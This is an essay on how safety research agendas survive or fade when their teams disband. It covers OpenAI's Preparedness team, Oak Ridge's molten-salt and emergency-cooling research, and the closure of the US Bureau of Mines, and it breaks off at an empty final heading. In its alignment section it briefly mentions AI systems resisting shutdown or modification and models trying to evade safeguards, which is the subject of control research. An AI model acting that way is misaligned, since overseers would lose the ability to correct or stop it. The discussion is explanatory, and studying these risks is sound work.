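# What happens to a safety research agenda when its dedicated team disbands

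## What a research agenda is made of and what disbanding a team does to it

Safety research studies how a technology can do harm and how to prevent it. Companies and governments that work with hazardous technologies, from reactors and mines to artificial intelligence (AI), often set up teams for this research and often disband them some years later. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and had given the work to senior staff in other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that research leaders for each subject reported to the company's head of safety, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*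 (2026).

Both descriptions can fit a case in which specialists keep testing models for biological and cyber risks under managers who did not run the old team. "Disbanded" describes a change to the organisation chart, and readers cannot infer from it alone what happened to the research.

A research agenda is a set of linked questions that people pursue over years, with a view of which questions matter most and which methods should answer them. A dedicated team is a group with its own leader, staff and budget whose main job is to pursue one agenda. Disbanding means ending the team as a unit, whether its members leave or the organisation dismisses or reassigns them. One agenda gives rise to many projects, each with a product and a finishing date. A safety procedure is a rule that staff follow, such as requiring every model to pass a test before release. Staff can run a procedure for years without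 asking whether it still measures the right thing. That question belongs to the research agenda, so if the agenda ends and the procedure continues, the procedure can become outdated without anyone noticing.

### Alignment, and why companies do much of it

In AI, the agenda at stake is often alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, partly by rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer, and the result can differ from what they wanted. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, lists core problems on its website. The first is that human values are complex, vary with context and are hard to specify formally. Another is that a system with a goal has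 a reason to resist shutdown or modification, since either could prevent it from reaching that goal. Supervision also gets harder on tasks where the system outperforms people, because they struggle to tell a good answer from a plausible one.

Much of this work goes on inside the companies that build the models. They have the newest models first, along with the training data and computing power that large experiments need. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote in their October 2026 letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that company staff also "see risks before anyone else". Some outside groups contribute too. For example, the non-profit Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute work on ways to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to evade its safeguards. Safety researchers inside a company depend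 on an employer with other priorities, and there are few of them. Arb Research estimated that safety staff made up less than 5 percent of all staff at each of five large AI companies.

The same survey shows that a lab can have safety teams and a risk procedure without a public research agenda. In late 2025 OpenAI had many safety teams and a published risk procedure, the Preparedness Framework, but Arb Research found no public alignment agenda there, only one researcher's personal views. OpenAI may well have had an internal plan. The survey used only public information, and its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. Google DeepMind had teams, a procedure and a published research plan. A team can also continue after giving part of its agenda less attention. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, published negative results on sparse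 autoencoders, a tool for picking out the concepts a model uses. The team gave that work lower priority but continued to operate.

Arb Research defines an agenda more loosely, as work that has similar methods or aims, or a common circle of collaborators. It therefore includes "iterative alignment", the repeated adjustment of a model's outputs. It estimates that more than 500 people work on this agenda, which it calls leaderless. Under the stricter definition above, iterative alignment is closer to a common practice, since nobody decides which questions come first. The difference matters after a reorganisation, because a company can truthfully say that hundreds of people do alignment work even if nobody pursues the questions the old team thought most important.

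### The six parts

An agenda needs people, written records, tools and data, money and computing power, a mandate, and a shared judgment of what to try next. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) takes a similar approach to how a state could give up nuclear weapons for good. It describes the unravelling of a weapons complex's materials, competencies, meanings and institutions.

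People matter most because they hold tacit knowledge, the know-how that they pass on by working together and that written records do not capture. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed a new type of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The inventors published papers, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working model built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

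A later case suggests how long such a gap can last. For about twenty years, a Moscow group reported that sapphire crystals had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million, while nobody outside Moscow got much above 50 million. Q rises as a vibration takes longer to die away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. A Glasgow group exchanged week-long visits with Moscow in 1998, failed, kept trying, and passed 100 million only in June 1999, when a Moscow researcher came back for another week. The Glasgow group learned techniques, such as hanging the crystal from a much shorter thread, but also patience, since the visitor would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before believing a reading. The Moscow team still existed and wanted to help, whereas the successors of a disbanded team may have nobody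 to visit.

Members of a disbanded team best preserve its research agenda when several of them move together or remain available to whoever takes over. Scattering them across unrelated jobs can lose the know-how even if none of them leaves the company.

Written records are easy to keep and can outlast everyone who worked on the agenda. They hold explicit knowledge, which Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two scholars of weapons technology, define as knowledge that people can store and copy "by impersonal means" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Records fail when nobody makes them, nobody can find them, or nobody is left who can interpret them. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have had trouble with the first two. FAS's *Classified Nuclear Weapon Drawings Missing at Labs* describes a report in which a government inspector concluded that the laboratories could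 not always find the drawings that showed how they had actually built particular weapons.

The best-documented loss concerns Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead. When the agency in charge of US warheads needed more of it in the 2000s, it no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the expert staff had retired or left, according to a congressional audit by GAO, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. GAO found that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year and that the agency spent $69 million on Fogbank production problems. It also faulted the agency's management for failing to carry out its own plan for this risk. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) had made a similar prediction, that if design stops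 and no new generation learns the craft, starting again will partly be a matter of reinvention. Fogbank suggests that reinvention is possible when an owner wants the lost work badly enough to accept the delay and expense, but few safety agendas have an owner that determined.

People who never met a team can take up its agenda by using its tools and data. Collins notes that "turnkey" equipment, which works without special skill, removes the need for some tacit knowledge. Anthropic has made its model-auditing tool Petri open source, so outsiders could keep using it if its makers dispersed. But models change every few months, and a tool that nobody maintains soon stops working on the current ones. Some tools also need access to a model's internals, which the company can withdraw.

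Money and computing power remain available after a team disbands if the organisation has committed them to the research questions. More often it has committed them to the team, and they return to the general pool. According to Lawfare, OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to its Superalignment team. The pledge had no obvious recipient after that team disbanded.

A mandate is a group's recognized right to ask a question, get the access it needs and have its answer heard. A law, a charter or a named office can preserve it through a change of staff. Without one of these, it tends to rest on custom, and an organisation can take it away without announcing anything. The Next Web made this point about Preparedness, writing that a named team had owned the decision on whether a model was too dangerous, and that regulators, reporters and staff could all hold that team to it.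 A mandate also depends on what people expect to happen to them if they speak. Korbak and colleagues, who are parties to the dispute, wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to consult outside experts. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI attributes the dismissals to a breach of trust over sensitive information and denies that they were about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, staff have less of a mandate when they no longer know which conversations are allowed.

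The last part, shared judgment of what to try next, is the hardest to see from outside. It includes knowing which failures were informative, which results to distrust and when to persist. A physicist told Collins that nobody would have the patience to line up a helium-neon laser without knowing that it could work: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Such judgment survives when successors have worked beside the old team, and to a lesser degree when the team writes down its reasons along with its results. It can disappear while every member is still employed, because they stop meeting. Losing it is not always harmful. The source laboratory for one version of the gas laser gave others the impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely, and one laboratory could not do it. Two others built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates and the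 other with electrodes made from aluminium banister rail.

### Ways to disband a team

Closing a team and dismissing its staff removes the people, the budget and the mandate almost at once. It also leaves the staff free to regroup, and an employer who hires several of them together gets much of their shared judgment. Transferring the work to another body can also weaken the agenda, because some staff will not move and the new host may keep the budget line but give the research questions lower priority.

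Embedding means placing safety staff inside research or product teams and under those teams' managers. For example, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president in July 2026. Embedding has the advantage of putting safety staff next to the engineers who can fix a problem, while a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, as The Next Web concedes. Embedded staff keep their jobs, tools and access but lose control over their own priorities, and perhaps the colleague whose job was to combine their separate findings.

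Sometimes the leaders leave first. If executives listened to the team because they trusted its leaders, the team loses its mandate when those leaders go, and the organisation may then dissolve what remains or let it shrink. An organisation can also rename a team and give it a new purpose. This is the easiest form of disbanding to miss, because the staff and budget can stay the same while the research questions change. A group that studied whether a model deceives its users might become a "trust" group that handles user complaints.

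### Five outcomes and a test

None of these forms determines what happens to the agenda. Suppose a company breaks up the team that studies why its home batteries catch fire. Five things can follow.

- **The agenda continues in place.** The battery designers take on two of the team's chemists and keep working through the same questions.
- **It continues elsewhere.** A university hires the chemists, who resume the work on a public grant.
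- **It is split up.** The designers study overheating and the software staff study charging faults, but nobody asks any longer how one leads to the other.
- **It lies dormant.** The chemists move to other products, the test rig goes into storage with its manuals, and the company starts again after a fire six years later.
- **It ends.** The company scraps the rig, the chemists retire and nobody takes up the questions again.

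An agenda can also end successfully, when someone has answered its questions. For years, a dormant agenda looks the same as one that has ended, until someone revives it or its last usable parts are lost.

A researcher can test whether an agenda has survived by listing the team's questions from before it disbanded, using its own papers, plans and budgets, and checking on them one, two and five or more years later. Each check should establish who works on each question, with what resources, and with what right to be heard. The first check can make the agenda look healthier than it is, because papers already in progress keep appearing for about a year after a team has gone. The second shows whether the organisation has given people time for the questions. After five years, the work will last only if newcomers are doing some of it.

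Counting publications is a poor substitute. Arb Research lists organisations it knew were active but that had published no technical safety work that year. Secondary lists also contain mistakes. A commenter on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* found that its entry for AE Studio included invented titles. The test also can't separate the effect of disbanding from a decline that was already under way if it is applied to only one team. To do that, researchers would need to compare the team with similar ones that stayed together.

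## Oak Ridge in the 1970s: molten-salt reactors and reactor safety research

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee offers a rough comparison of this kind. In the early 1970s, one group of its engineers was developing a reactor that ran on molten salt, while another studied whether the emergency cooling systems of ordinary reactors would work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, funded both groups. They competed for money with the fast breeder reactor, the favourite project of Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division. The government ended the molten-salt programme for good in 1976, and no reactor of that type ran anywhere until 2023. The cooling research continued into the 1980s under a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

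### How a molten-salt reactor works

A molten-salt reactor of the Oak Ridge type uses liquid fuel, whereas an ordinary power reactor uses solid rods of uranium fuel cooled by high-pressure water. Engineers dissolve uranium in a mixture of fluoride salts, heat it to about 1,200°F (650°C) and pump it through channels in a graphite core. The chain reaction runs only inside the core, because graphite slows the neutrons that split uranium atoms, and slow neutrons split them more readily. The hot salt then transfers its heat to a second salt that contains no fuel, and returns to the core.

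The designers had several reasons to think this safer. The salt barely evaporates at working temperature, so the system needs no high pressure, and a broken pipe would not release a burst of steam. Greenstreet (1992) points out in *History of the Engineering Technology Division* that the reactor also cannot have the reaction between hot metal and water that worried the engineers of ordinary reactors. The salt also expands as it heats, and according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *MSRE's 50th*, this pushes some of the fuel out of the core and stops the reaction without operator action.

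One drawback of the design is that everything the fuel touches becomes intensely radioactive, so crews have to do repairs by remote control. H. G. MacPherson, who led the programme from 1956 to 1960, admitted this in his memoir, *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985), but argued that little would drive the radioactivity out of the building in an accident. The memoir also gives most of the programme's costs and dates.

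The molten-salt programme was only partly a safety agenda. From 1960 the AEC's support depended on the reactor's promise as a breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, rather than on its safety. Planners feared that natural uranium would run short, and thorium, a fairly common metal, turns into usable uranium-233 when it absorbs neutrons.

### The experiment of 1965 to 1969

The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment started up in June 1965. Its engineers designed it to produce 10 megawatts of heat, but it reached only 8 because they had miscalculated the heat transfer. It generated no electricity, and blowers sent the heat up a stack. After a long shakedown, it ran reliably from December 1966, including one run of six months. By the end, it had logged more than 13,000 hours at full power, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Time Warp*, or about a year and a half in total.

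In 1968 the crew took only four days to remove the original uranium from the salt. They replaced it with uranium-233, which no reactor had run on before. They added a little plutonium in 1969 but never added thorium, which the designers had left out to keep the experiment simple. The experiment showed that a molten-salt reactor could burn the fuel that a thorium breeder would make, but did not test whether it could also make that fuel.

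According to the laboratory's later account, the reactor had done everything asked of it when it shut down in December 1969, but the laboratory's managers were less satisfied at the time. Energy from Thorium's *50th anniversary of MSRE shutdown* (2019), on a website that promotes the technology, reproduces a letter to Shaw from Floyd Culler, the laboratory's assistant director. Culler wrote that they were closing the reactor "with great reluctance" and that more experiments on the fuel's chemistry, and a full load of plutonium, would be valuable. The reactor was closed to free money for other parts of the programme. Staff who ran reactors elsewhere had warned one of the Oak Ridge team that "it's just a matter of time until you're cancelled" once you shut your reactor down.

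The experiment had also exposed three problems. Helium collected in and weakened Hastelloy N, the nickel alloy that held the salt. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, passed through hot metal and could have reached the air. Tellurium, which forms when uranium splits, was making tiny cracks on the inside of the pipes.

### Two cancellations

In 1972 Oak Ridge proposed to build a larger breeder over 11 years for $350 million. The White House science office asked Shaw's division to assess the technology, and the division stressed how hard the remaining problems would be to solve. By then the AEC had committed to the fast breeder, which is cooled by liquid sodium and turns common uranium into plutonium. Spending on that programme was heading for about $400 million a year. The AEC turned Oak Ridge down, and on January 29, 1973 it announced it would end the molten-salt work, which cost $5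 million a year and directly employed about 100 people. Krause (1973) reported in *Molten Salt*, a local newspaper article, that they were bitterly disappointed but hardly surprised. Some had seen the end coming since 1967.

In January 1974, the AEC restarted the programme. MacPherson wrote that he never understood why. The restart gives a rare indication of how much a short gap sets back a programme. Oak Ridge had kept its buildings, its records and many of its former staff, yet a considerable part of the effort in 1974 went into reassembling a team and preparing equipment, according to Energy from Thorium's history of the programme. The new director had not led the old programme, but J. R. Engel, who had helped run the experimental reactor, took charge of the reactor engineers' share of the work, and Greenstreet's staff lists show that several others also returned.

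*Program Plan for Development of Molten-Salt Breeder Reactors* (McNeese, 1974) set out the revived team's plans, from better alloys to methods for cleaning the fuel. The team quickly developed an alloy that resisted the tellurium cracks and worked out how to trap the tritium. A year after the team disbanded, its agenda could still be recovered, at some expense, because the people who understood it worked nearby.

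Despite the programme's recovery, the government shut it down again in 1976, after Oak Ridge had asked for about $720 million over 11 years. The official reason was the budget, but Greenstreet writes that officials thought the programme diverted attention and resources from the fast breeder. The 1972 assessment predated the solutions to the tritium and tellurium problems, and MacPherson believed that nobody in government had ever updated it.

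### Why Weinberg lost his job

Alvin Weinberg, the laboratory's director and the best-known champion of molten salt, lost his post after the experiment closed but before the first cancellation. Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, told him in 1972 that it was dismissing him. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973. According to *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2008), a National Academy of Engineering memorial tribute, his views on nuclear energy, and above all his growing concern about reactor safety, had put him at odds with the AEC.

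Weinberg gave a broader explanation in a late interview, quoted in Nuclear Green's *Milton Shaw Part I* (2008). He said he thought the AEC had decided that his views were "out of touch" with where the industry was going. He described Shaw as single-mindedly committed to building the fast breeder. In his memoir he added that Shaw had little confidence in him or in Oak Ridge, which was promoting a rival reactor.

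These explanations are hard to separate because Oak Ridge caused Shaw trouble on both counts. While Weinberg was losing his job, engineers from his laboratory were testifying publicly that the AEC did not know enough about emergency cooling. The accounts also come from Weinberg and people honouring him, and the AEC and Union Carbide may have seen the matter differently.

Weinberg's removal probably did not end the molten-salt programme. Staff had expected the end for years before he left, and the AEC restarted the work within weeks of his formal resignation. Although he was a powerful director, he had been unable to protect the programme while in office.

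### From archive to revival

MacPherson wrote in 1985 that molten-salt reactor technology was "exceedingly well documented". Oak Ridge had issued 36 periodic progress reports, the last covering the period to February 1976, along with long technical reviews. A little design work continued, and in 1980 Engel and colleagues published a design for a simpler reactor that could run for 30 years without fuel reprocessing. Otherwise, according to Energy from Thorium, the laboratory kept the old reactor under minimal care and sent the files to storage. The staff moved to other projects and grew old; an engineer who joined the experiment at 30 in 1965 would have turned 65 in 2000.

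The reactor itself had meanwhile become a hazard. The crew had drained the fuel into tanks, where it cooled and set solid. Radiation did not break down the hot liquid salt, which was one of its attractions, but in the cold solid, radiation slowly freed fluorine. The fluorine turned some of the uranium into a gas that spread through the pipework. Oak Ridge discovered this in 1994. An independent panel reported on it that year, and a National Academies study of what to do with the salts later drew on the panel's report. One estimate put the clean-up at $130 million, or 26 times the programme's 1973 budget, unadjusted for inflation. The reports ended in 1976, so they could not have recorded what happened to the reactor over the next 18 years. A standing team might have found the uranium sooner.

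In the 2000s enthusiasts began scanning the Oak Ridge reports and sharing them online. Energy from Thorium's collection includes the laboratory's 1972 review of molten-salt technology and the AEC's discouraging assessment of it. Another open archive has converted McNeese's plan into searchable text. People who had never met the Oak Ridge team could now read its findings, and new companies and a large Chinese programme took up molten-salt reactors.

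China began its programme in 2011. Its experimental reactor in Gansu province, TMSR-LF1, reached a sustained chain reaction in October 2023 and full power in June 2024, according to a Taiwanese news article, 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026). Operators added thorium in October 2024, and in November 2025 they announced that some of it had turned into uranium inside the reactor. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Achieves Thorium-uranium Nuclear Fuel Conversion in Molten-salt Reactor* (2025) presents this as a world first. Oak Ridge had never run this test. TMSR-LF1 produces only 2 megawatts of heat, a quarter of what the American reactor produced. As of October 2026, China planned to build a 10-megawatt research reactor next and a 100-megawatt demonstration plant by about 2035.

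The timetable suggests that the reports left out a lot. Oak Ridge took five years from the start of design to a working reactor, and MacPherson credited a "tremendous head start" from staff who had already worked on a molten-salt engine for aircraft. The Chinese team took 12 years, even though it could draw on the Oak Ridge results. Some of the difference must have other causes, such as the need to choose a site, build up an industry and satisfy a modern regulator.

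Much of the effort has gone into materials. Chinese researchers developed a nickel alloy, GH3535, and report that it corrodes far more slowly, but 蕃新聞 still names the life of pipes and vessels in hot, radioactive salt as the main obstacle to a commercial plant. In October 2026 the company Thorizon and the Dutch research organisation TNO started a corrosion programme to produce the measurements and models they need to qualify materials for molten-salt reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorizon, TNO launch MSR materials programme* (2026). Old test results can help researchers choose which alloys to try, but they cannot show how a particular company's metal will behave in its own salt over decades.

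The people reviving molten-salt reactors have had to relearn some of what the Oak Ridge team knew, but they also have to answer questions that the team never reached. MacPherson himself described the development of large components as "primitive" in 1985, and nobody at Oak Ridge had run a plant long enough to learn how one ages.

### Emergency cooling and the 1972 hearings

The laboratory's other agenda was the safety of reactors already running. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive atoms in it continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. For years the AEC had treated the containment building as a last barrier that would hold even if emergency cooling failed. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge concluded that containment might not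 hold in the new, larger plants. According to the NRC's short official history, public safety from then on depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

The AEC nevertheless cut its spending on safety research for ordinary reactors. According to *Containing the Atom*, a history on the NRC's website, this spending fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, as budgets tightened and Shaw moved money to the breeder. The government's budget office had asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it already considered reactors safe enough to license.

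Late in 1970 researchers in Idaho heated a small model core, let its water escape through a break and turned on the emergency water supply. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was nine inches long and differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result surprised everyone, and engineers had not predicted it with the methods they used for such accidents. When the AEC's regulators looked into it, they learned that the Idaho researchers had already dismantled the model to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the 12 people on that work were about to lose their jobs.

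Oak Ridge scientists added to the worry when they tested the cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the fuel. They found that the tubes might swell by more than 100 percent in an accident and block the flow of water, whereas industry experiments had suggested they would swell by no more than 60 percent. The cladding also became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, although manufacturers held that it would survive up to 2,700°F.

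The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet until the Washington Post reported them in May 1971. In June it hurried out interim rules that limited cladding temperature in an accident to 2,300°F. Critics, led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, attacked the rules as vague, and in January 1972 the AEC opened public hearings on them. Ford and Kendall (1974), writing from the critics' side, list the participants: the AEC's regulators, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 utilities and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. AEC employees made up the hearing board.

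Four Oak Ridge specialists testified that the cladding begins to react uncontrollably with steam somewhere between 2,100°F and 2,300°F, and that existing data were not enough to guarantee it would stay cooler than that. The lower end of that range was below the limit the AEC had just set. In December 1973 the AEC issued stricter rules and lowered the limit to 2,200°F.

### What the regulator's research office continued

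By then the AEC was changing how it ran the research. In 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw's division and pushed for much more funding for it. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act, which gave reactor development to one new agency and regulation to another, the NRC. The act itself created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research within the NRC.

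The change of owner hardly interrupted the work at Oak Ridge. Engineers there had begun planning a large test rig in 1971 and enlarged it in 1972, while the hearings were under way. The rig held 49 electrically heated rods, the size of real fuel rods, in hot pressurised water. The team used it to measure how fast the rods heated up when the water escaped. They ran the first such test in February 1975, just after the NRC opened, and the programme continued until 1982. In a companion project that began in 1974, the team heated pressurised cladding tubes until they burst, first about 110 singly and then in bundles of up to 64. They concluded that a complete blockage was highly improbable.

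That conclusion answered the question Oak Ridge had raised in 1971, and some of the same people had helped reach it. C. G. Lawson and R. H. Chapman had both worked on the early cladding tests. Lawson testified in 1972, both men helped plan the enlarged rig, and Chapman then managed the burst tests throughout.

The NRC also took over the largest project, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho, a 50-megawatt reactor that operators would deliberately deprive of coolant. The AEC had planned the first tests with nuclear fuel for 1971, but poor management, a redesign and a shortage of money delayed them until December 1978. The tests continued until 1985.

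The agenda as a whole continued in place, but one of its most important questions went mostly unstudied. From 1966 the AEC's outside advisory committee on reactor safety had asked for research on designs that could withstand a melted core even if emergency cooling failed. Shaw's division ignored the request, and the Ergen task force had recommended only a small effort. Oak Ridge eventually converted an older test plant to study a narrower question, how radioactive particles behave in severe accidents.

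### Why only one agenda went dormant

*Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, an opinion piece in Physics Today, says that the same policy, Shaw's, cut back and later ended both safety research and work on alternative reactors at the national laboratories. Safety research was indeed cut back in the late 1960s, but the piece's account doesn't explain why Oak Ridge's safety tests continued for years after the AEC was abolished.

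Demand seems the best explanation. In 1971 eleven nuclear plants were operating and the AEC was reviewing applications for more than fifty others. Regulators had to decide on each application, and opponents could challenge any decision that lacked evidence. No operator needed molten-salt research to keep a power station open. Two industry groups, one including 15 utilities, had studied the molten-salt reactor and reported favourably, but according to MacPherson the AEC ignored this evidence of support.

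The safety work was also spread more widely than the molten-salt work. In 1967 the AEC was paying 25 contractors for more than 50 safety projects, while only Oak Ridge really understood molten salt. MacPherson blamed the molten-salt programme's end on this narrow geographical support and the fast breeder's head start. Money was also a factor, because the programme's next step would have cost about ten times as much as anything before it, whereas safety researchers could learn something useful from a rig of a few dozen heated rods.

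The law came later and probably mattered less at first. The AEC had begun asking for more safety money in 1971, after the Idaho tests, and Ray reorganised the research in 1973, a year before Congress acted. The law added a legal duty that could outlast the public controversy. The law's separate effect is hard to measure because the plants kept running and the NRC would have needed research anyway.

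The molten-salt agenda did not end for lack of good engineers at Oak Ridge. Chapman, who ran the burst tests, had also worked on the restarted molten-salt programme. His skills were useful to both, so the laboratory could keep him when one of them closed. In 1983 Congress cancelled the Clinch River breeder, the project the AEC had been saving its money for. The molten-salt team had disbanded seven years earlier, and the government did not revive it.

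## The US Bureau of Mines and mine safety research, 1995 to 2026

When Congress abolished the AEC, the cooling researchers at Oak Ridge kept working at the same rigs under a new agency. Mine safety researchers faced a harsher disruption two decades later. In September 1995 Congress decided to close the US Bureau of Mines, which had employed them since 1910. Most of the bureau's work ended within months, but another agency took over its safety laboratories in Pittsburgh and in Spokane, Washington, along with their staff and equipment. The laboratories continued their work until 2025, when the government tried to dismiss the mining researchers at both sites. It gave up after nine months, by which time about a quarter of the Spokane researchers had left.

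### What the bureau's safety researchers did

In December 1907, explosions in American coal mines killed more than 600 people. The worst, at Monongah in West Virginia, killed 362 and remains the country's deadliest mining disaster, according to the official history *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research* (Breslin, 2010). Congress created the Bureau of Mines after a mine fire in Illinois killed another 259 people in 1909. At the time, almost four in every thousand American coal mine workers died on the job each year, roughly twice the rate in England or Prussia.

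The bureau could not make anyone act on its findings. Until 1941 its engineers needed the operator's permission even to enter a coal mine. They relied on training, public demonstrations, and research that might convince mine owners.

Coal dust was one of the bureau's first research subjects. A small ignition in a mine can throw settled dust into the air, where it catches fire. The blast raises more dust ahead of the flame, and the explosion can travel a long way. Engineers could not reproduce this in a laboratory or a scale model, so in December 1910 the bureau began digging its own mine at Bruceton, south of Pittsburgh. By October 1911 the mine had two parallel tunnels, each more than 700 feet long. That month, engineers set off a coal-dust explosion there in front of visitors. The air contained no flammable gas, so the explosion helped to prove that dust alone could destroy a mine.

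The bureau's engineers settled on rock dusting, in which workers spread powdered stone over the floor, walls and roof of a tunnel. An explosion lifts the stone along with the coal dust, and the stone absorbs heat that the flame needs to spread. The engineers had raised the idea by 1911, and in 1915 they began a trial in a working mine, hoping it would be more efficient than soaking the coal dust with water. By 1922 they had confirmed in the experimental mine that rock dusting helped prevent explosions.

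Mine owners took much longer to adopt rock dusting. In 1930 only 8 percent of underground mines producing bituminous coal, the common kind, used rock dust, although these were large mines with a third of the output. By 1950 the figure was still only 30 percent. In December 1951 an explosion killed 119 men at a mine in West Frankfort, Illinois, and poor rock dusting seemed to be part of the cause. The next year Congress passed a law requiring at least 65 percent of the dust on mine surfaces to be incombustible. More than 1,500 mines used rock dust for the first time in the law's first year. It took the disaster and the law to get rock dusting into the smaller mines, three decades after the researchers had established the main point.

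Falling roofs killed more miners than explosions did, even in 1907. In 1947 the bureau helped a coal company test long steel bolts that clamp the layers of rock above a tunnel into a strong beam. Ten years later, more than half of underground bituminous coal came from mines with bolted roofs. In the 1970s and 1980s the bureau helped develop scrubbers that removed more than 95 percent of breathable dust from the air, and breathing sets that gave an escaping miner an hour of oxygen.

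The agenda had been interrupted once before, during the Depression. The bureau survived, but it cut its staff from 755 to 501 between March and December 1933 and stopped its research on roof falls, explosives and underground machinery. Roof falls were the largest cause of death in coal mines, but the bureau did not give roof control much attention again until the 1940s.

### How Congress closed the bureau

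By the 1990s the bureau had few supporters. In 1994 a National Research Council committee noted that the industry it served had a worsening public image and that its parent, the Department of the Interior, mainly looked after public land. The bureau's managers proposed to save it by moving towards environmental research. In their 1994 plan, they wrote that the significant safety problems of 20 years earlier had "largely been solved or at least mitigated" and that research on them should shrink. The mining industry's association told them to scrap the plan. Before any vote to close the bureau, it was already losing researchers, as staff at the laboratories due to lose work began looking for other jobs.

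In 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress after campaigning on promises that included abolishing the bureau. The House voted only enough money for an orderly closure, while the Senate wanted the bureau to continue. In September 1995 the two chambers agreed to close it and move some of its functions elsewhere.

Murphy, a senior scientist at the Pittsburgh laboratory, reported in *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines* that about 1,200 people lost their jobs in March 1996 and about 600 moved to other agencies. The U.S. Department of the Interior put the dismissals at about 1,000 and reported that programmes worth almost $100 million, 66 percent of the bureau's total for 1995, had ended. The table follows Murphy's list.

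| Part of the bureau | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Health and safety research, Pittsburgh and Spokane | Moved to the Department of Energy, then to NIOSH |
| Environmental research, Pittsburgh | Moved to the Department of Energy |
| Materials research, Albany, Oregon | Moved to the Department of Energy |
| Minerals statistics and information | Moved in part to the US Geological Survey |
| Helium programme and Alaskan land surveys | Moved to the Bureau of Land Management |
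| Six other research centres | Closed |
| Policy analysis and university grants | Closed |

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies work-related injuries and illnesses. Its director, Linda Rosenstock, lobbied for the mining laboratories, and the White House budget office agreed in February 1996. NIOSH began managing them in June and formally took them over in October. It received 413 posts, 336 in Pittsburgh and 77 in Spokane, according to *Transfer of Bureau of Mines Health and Safety Research Programs*, a report to Congress by its parent agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

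Congress had also wanted NIOSH to keep the unit whole, to preserve "the collective experience and expertise of that group", and had recommended a new associate director for mining who would report directly to the head of NIOSH. NIOSH created the post. The researchers therefore changed employers but kept their colleagues and test equipment, and they had a senior manager responsible only for mining.

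The bureau's minerals work fared worse than its safety research. The Geological Survey took over the statistics and kept publishing the *Minerals Yearbook*, but the Washington offices that analysed minerals policy closed. A reduced staff could go on compiling the annual statistics because that work is closer to a procedure than to a research agenda. The materials researchers in Albany, like the safety researchers, moved together, but most of the bureau's laboratories were not offered that option.

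Even the safety agenda lost some parts. The Denver and Minneapolis centres closed. Denver had specialists in rock mechanics and in controlling the radioactive gas in uranium mines, while Minneapolis had studied diesel fumes, fires and the safety of surface machinery. Grants also ended for two groups of universities, one working on dust and the other on roof control. The dust group alone had trained dozens of graduate students. NIOSH kept most of the experienced researchers but lost one possible source of successors.

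Congress probably spared the Pittsburgh and Spokane laboratories for much the same reason that the nuclear regulator kept its research office. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which had taken over the bureau's inspectors in the 1970s, needed evidence to support the rules it wrote and enforced. Mining companies and unions disagreed about a great deal, but both found the research useful.

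### New priorities and the Sago disaster

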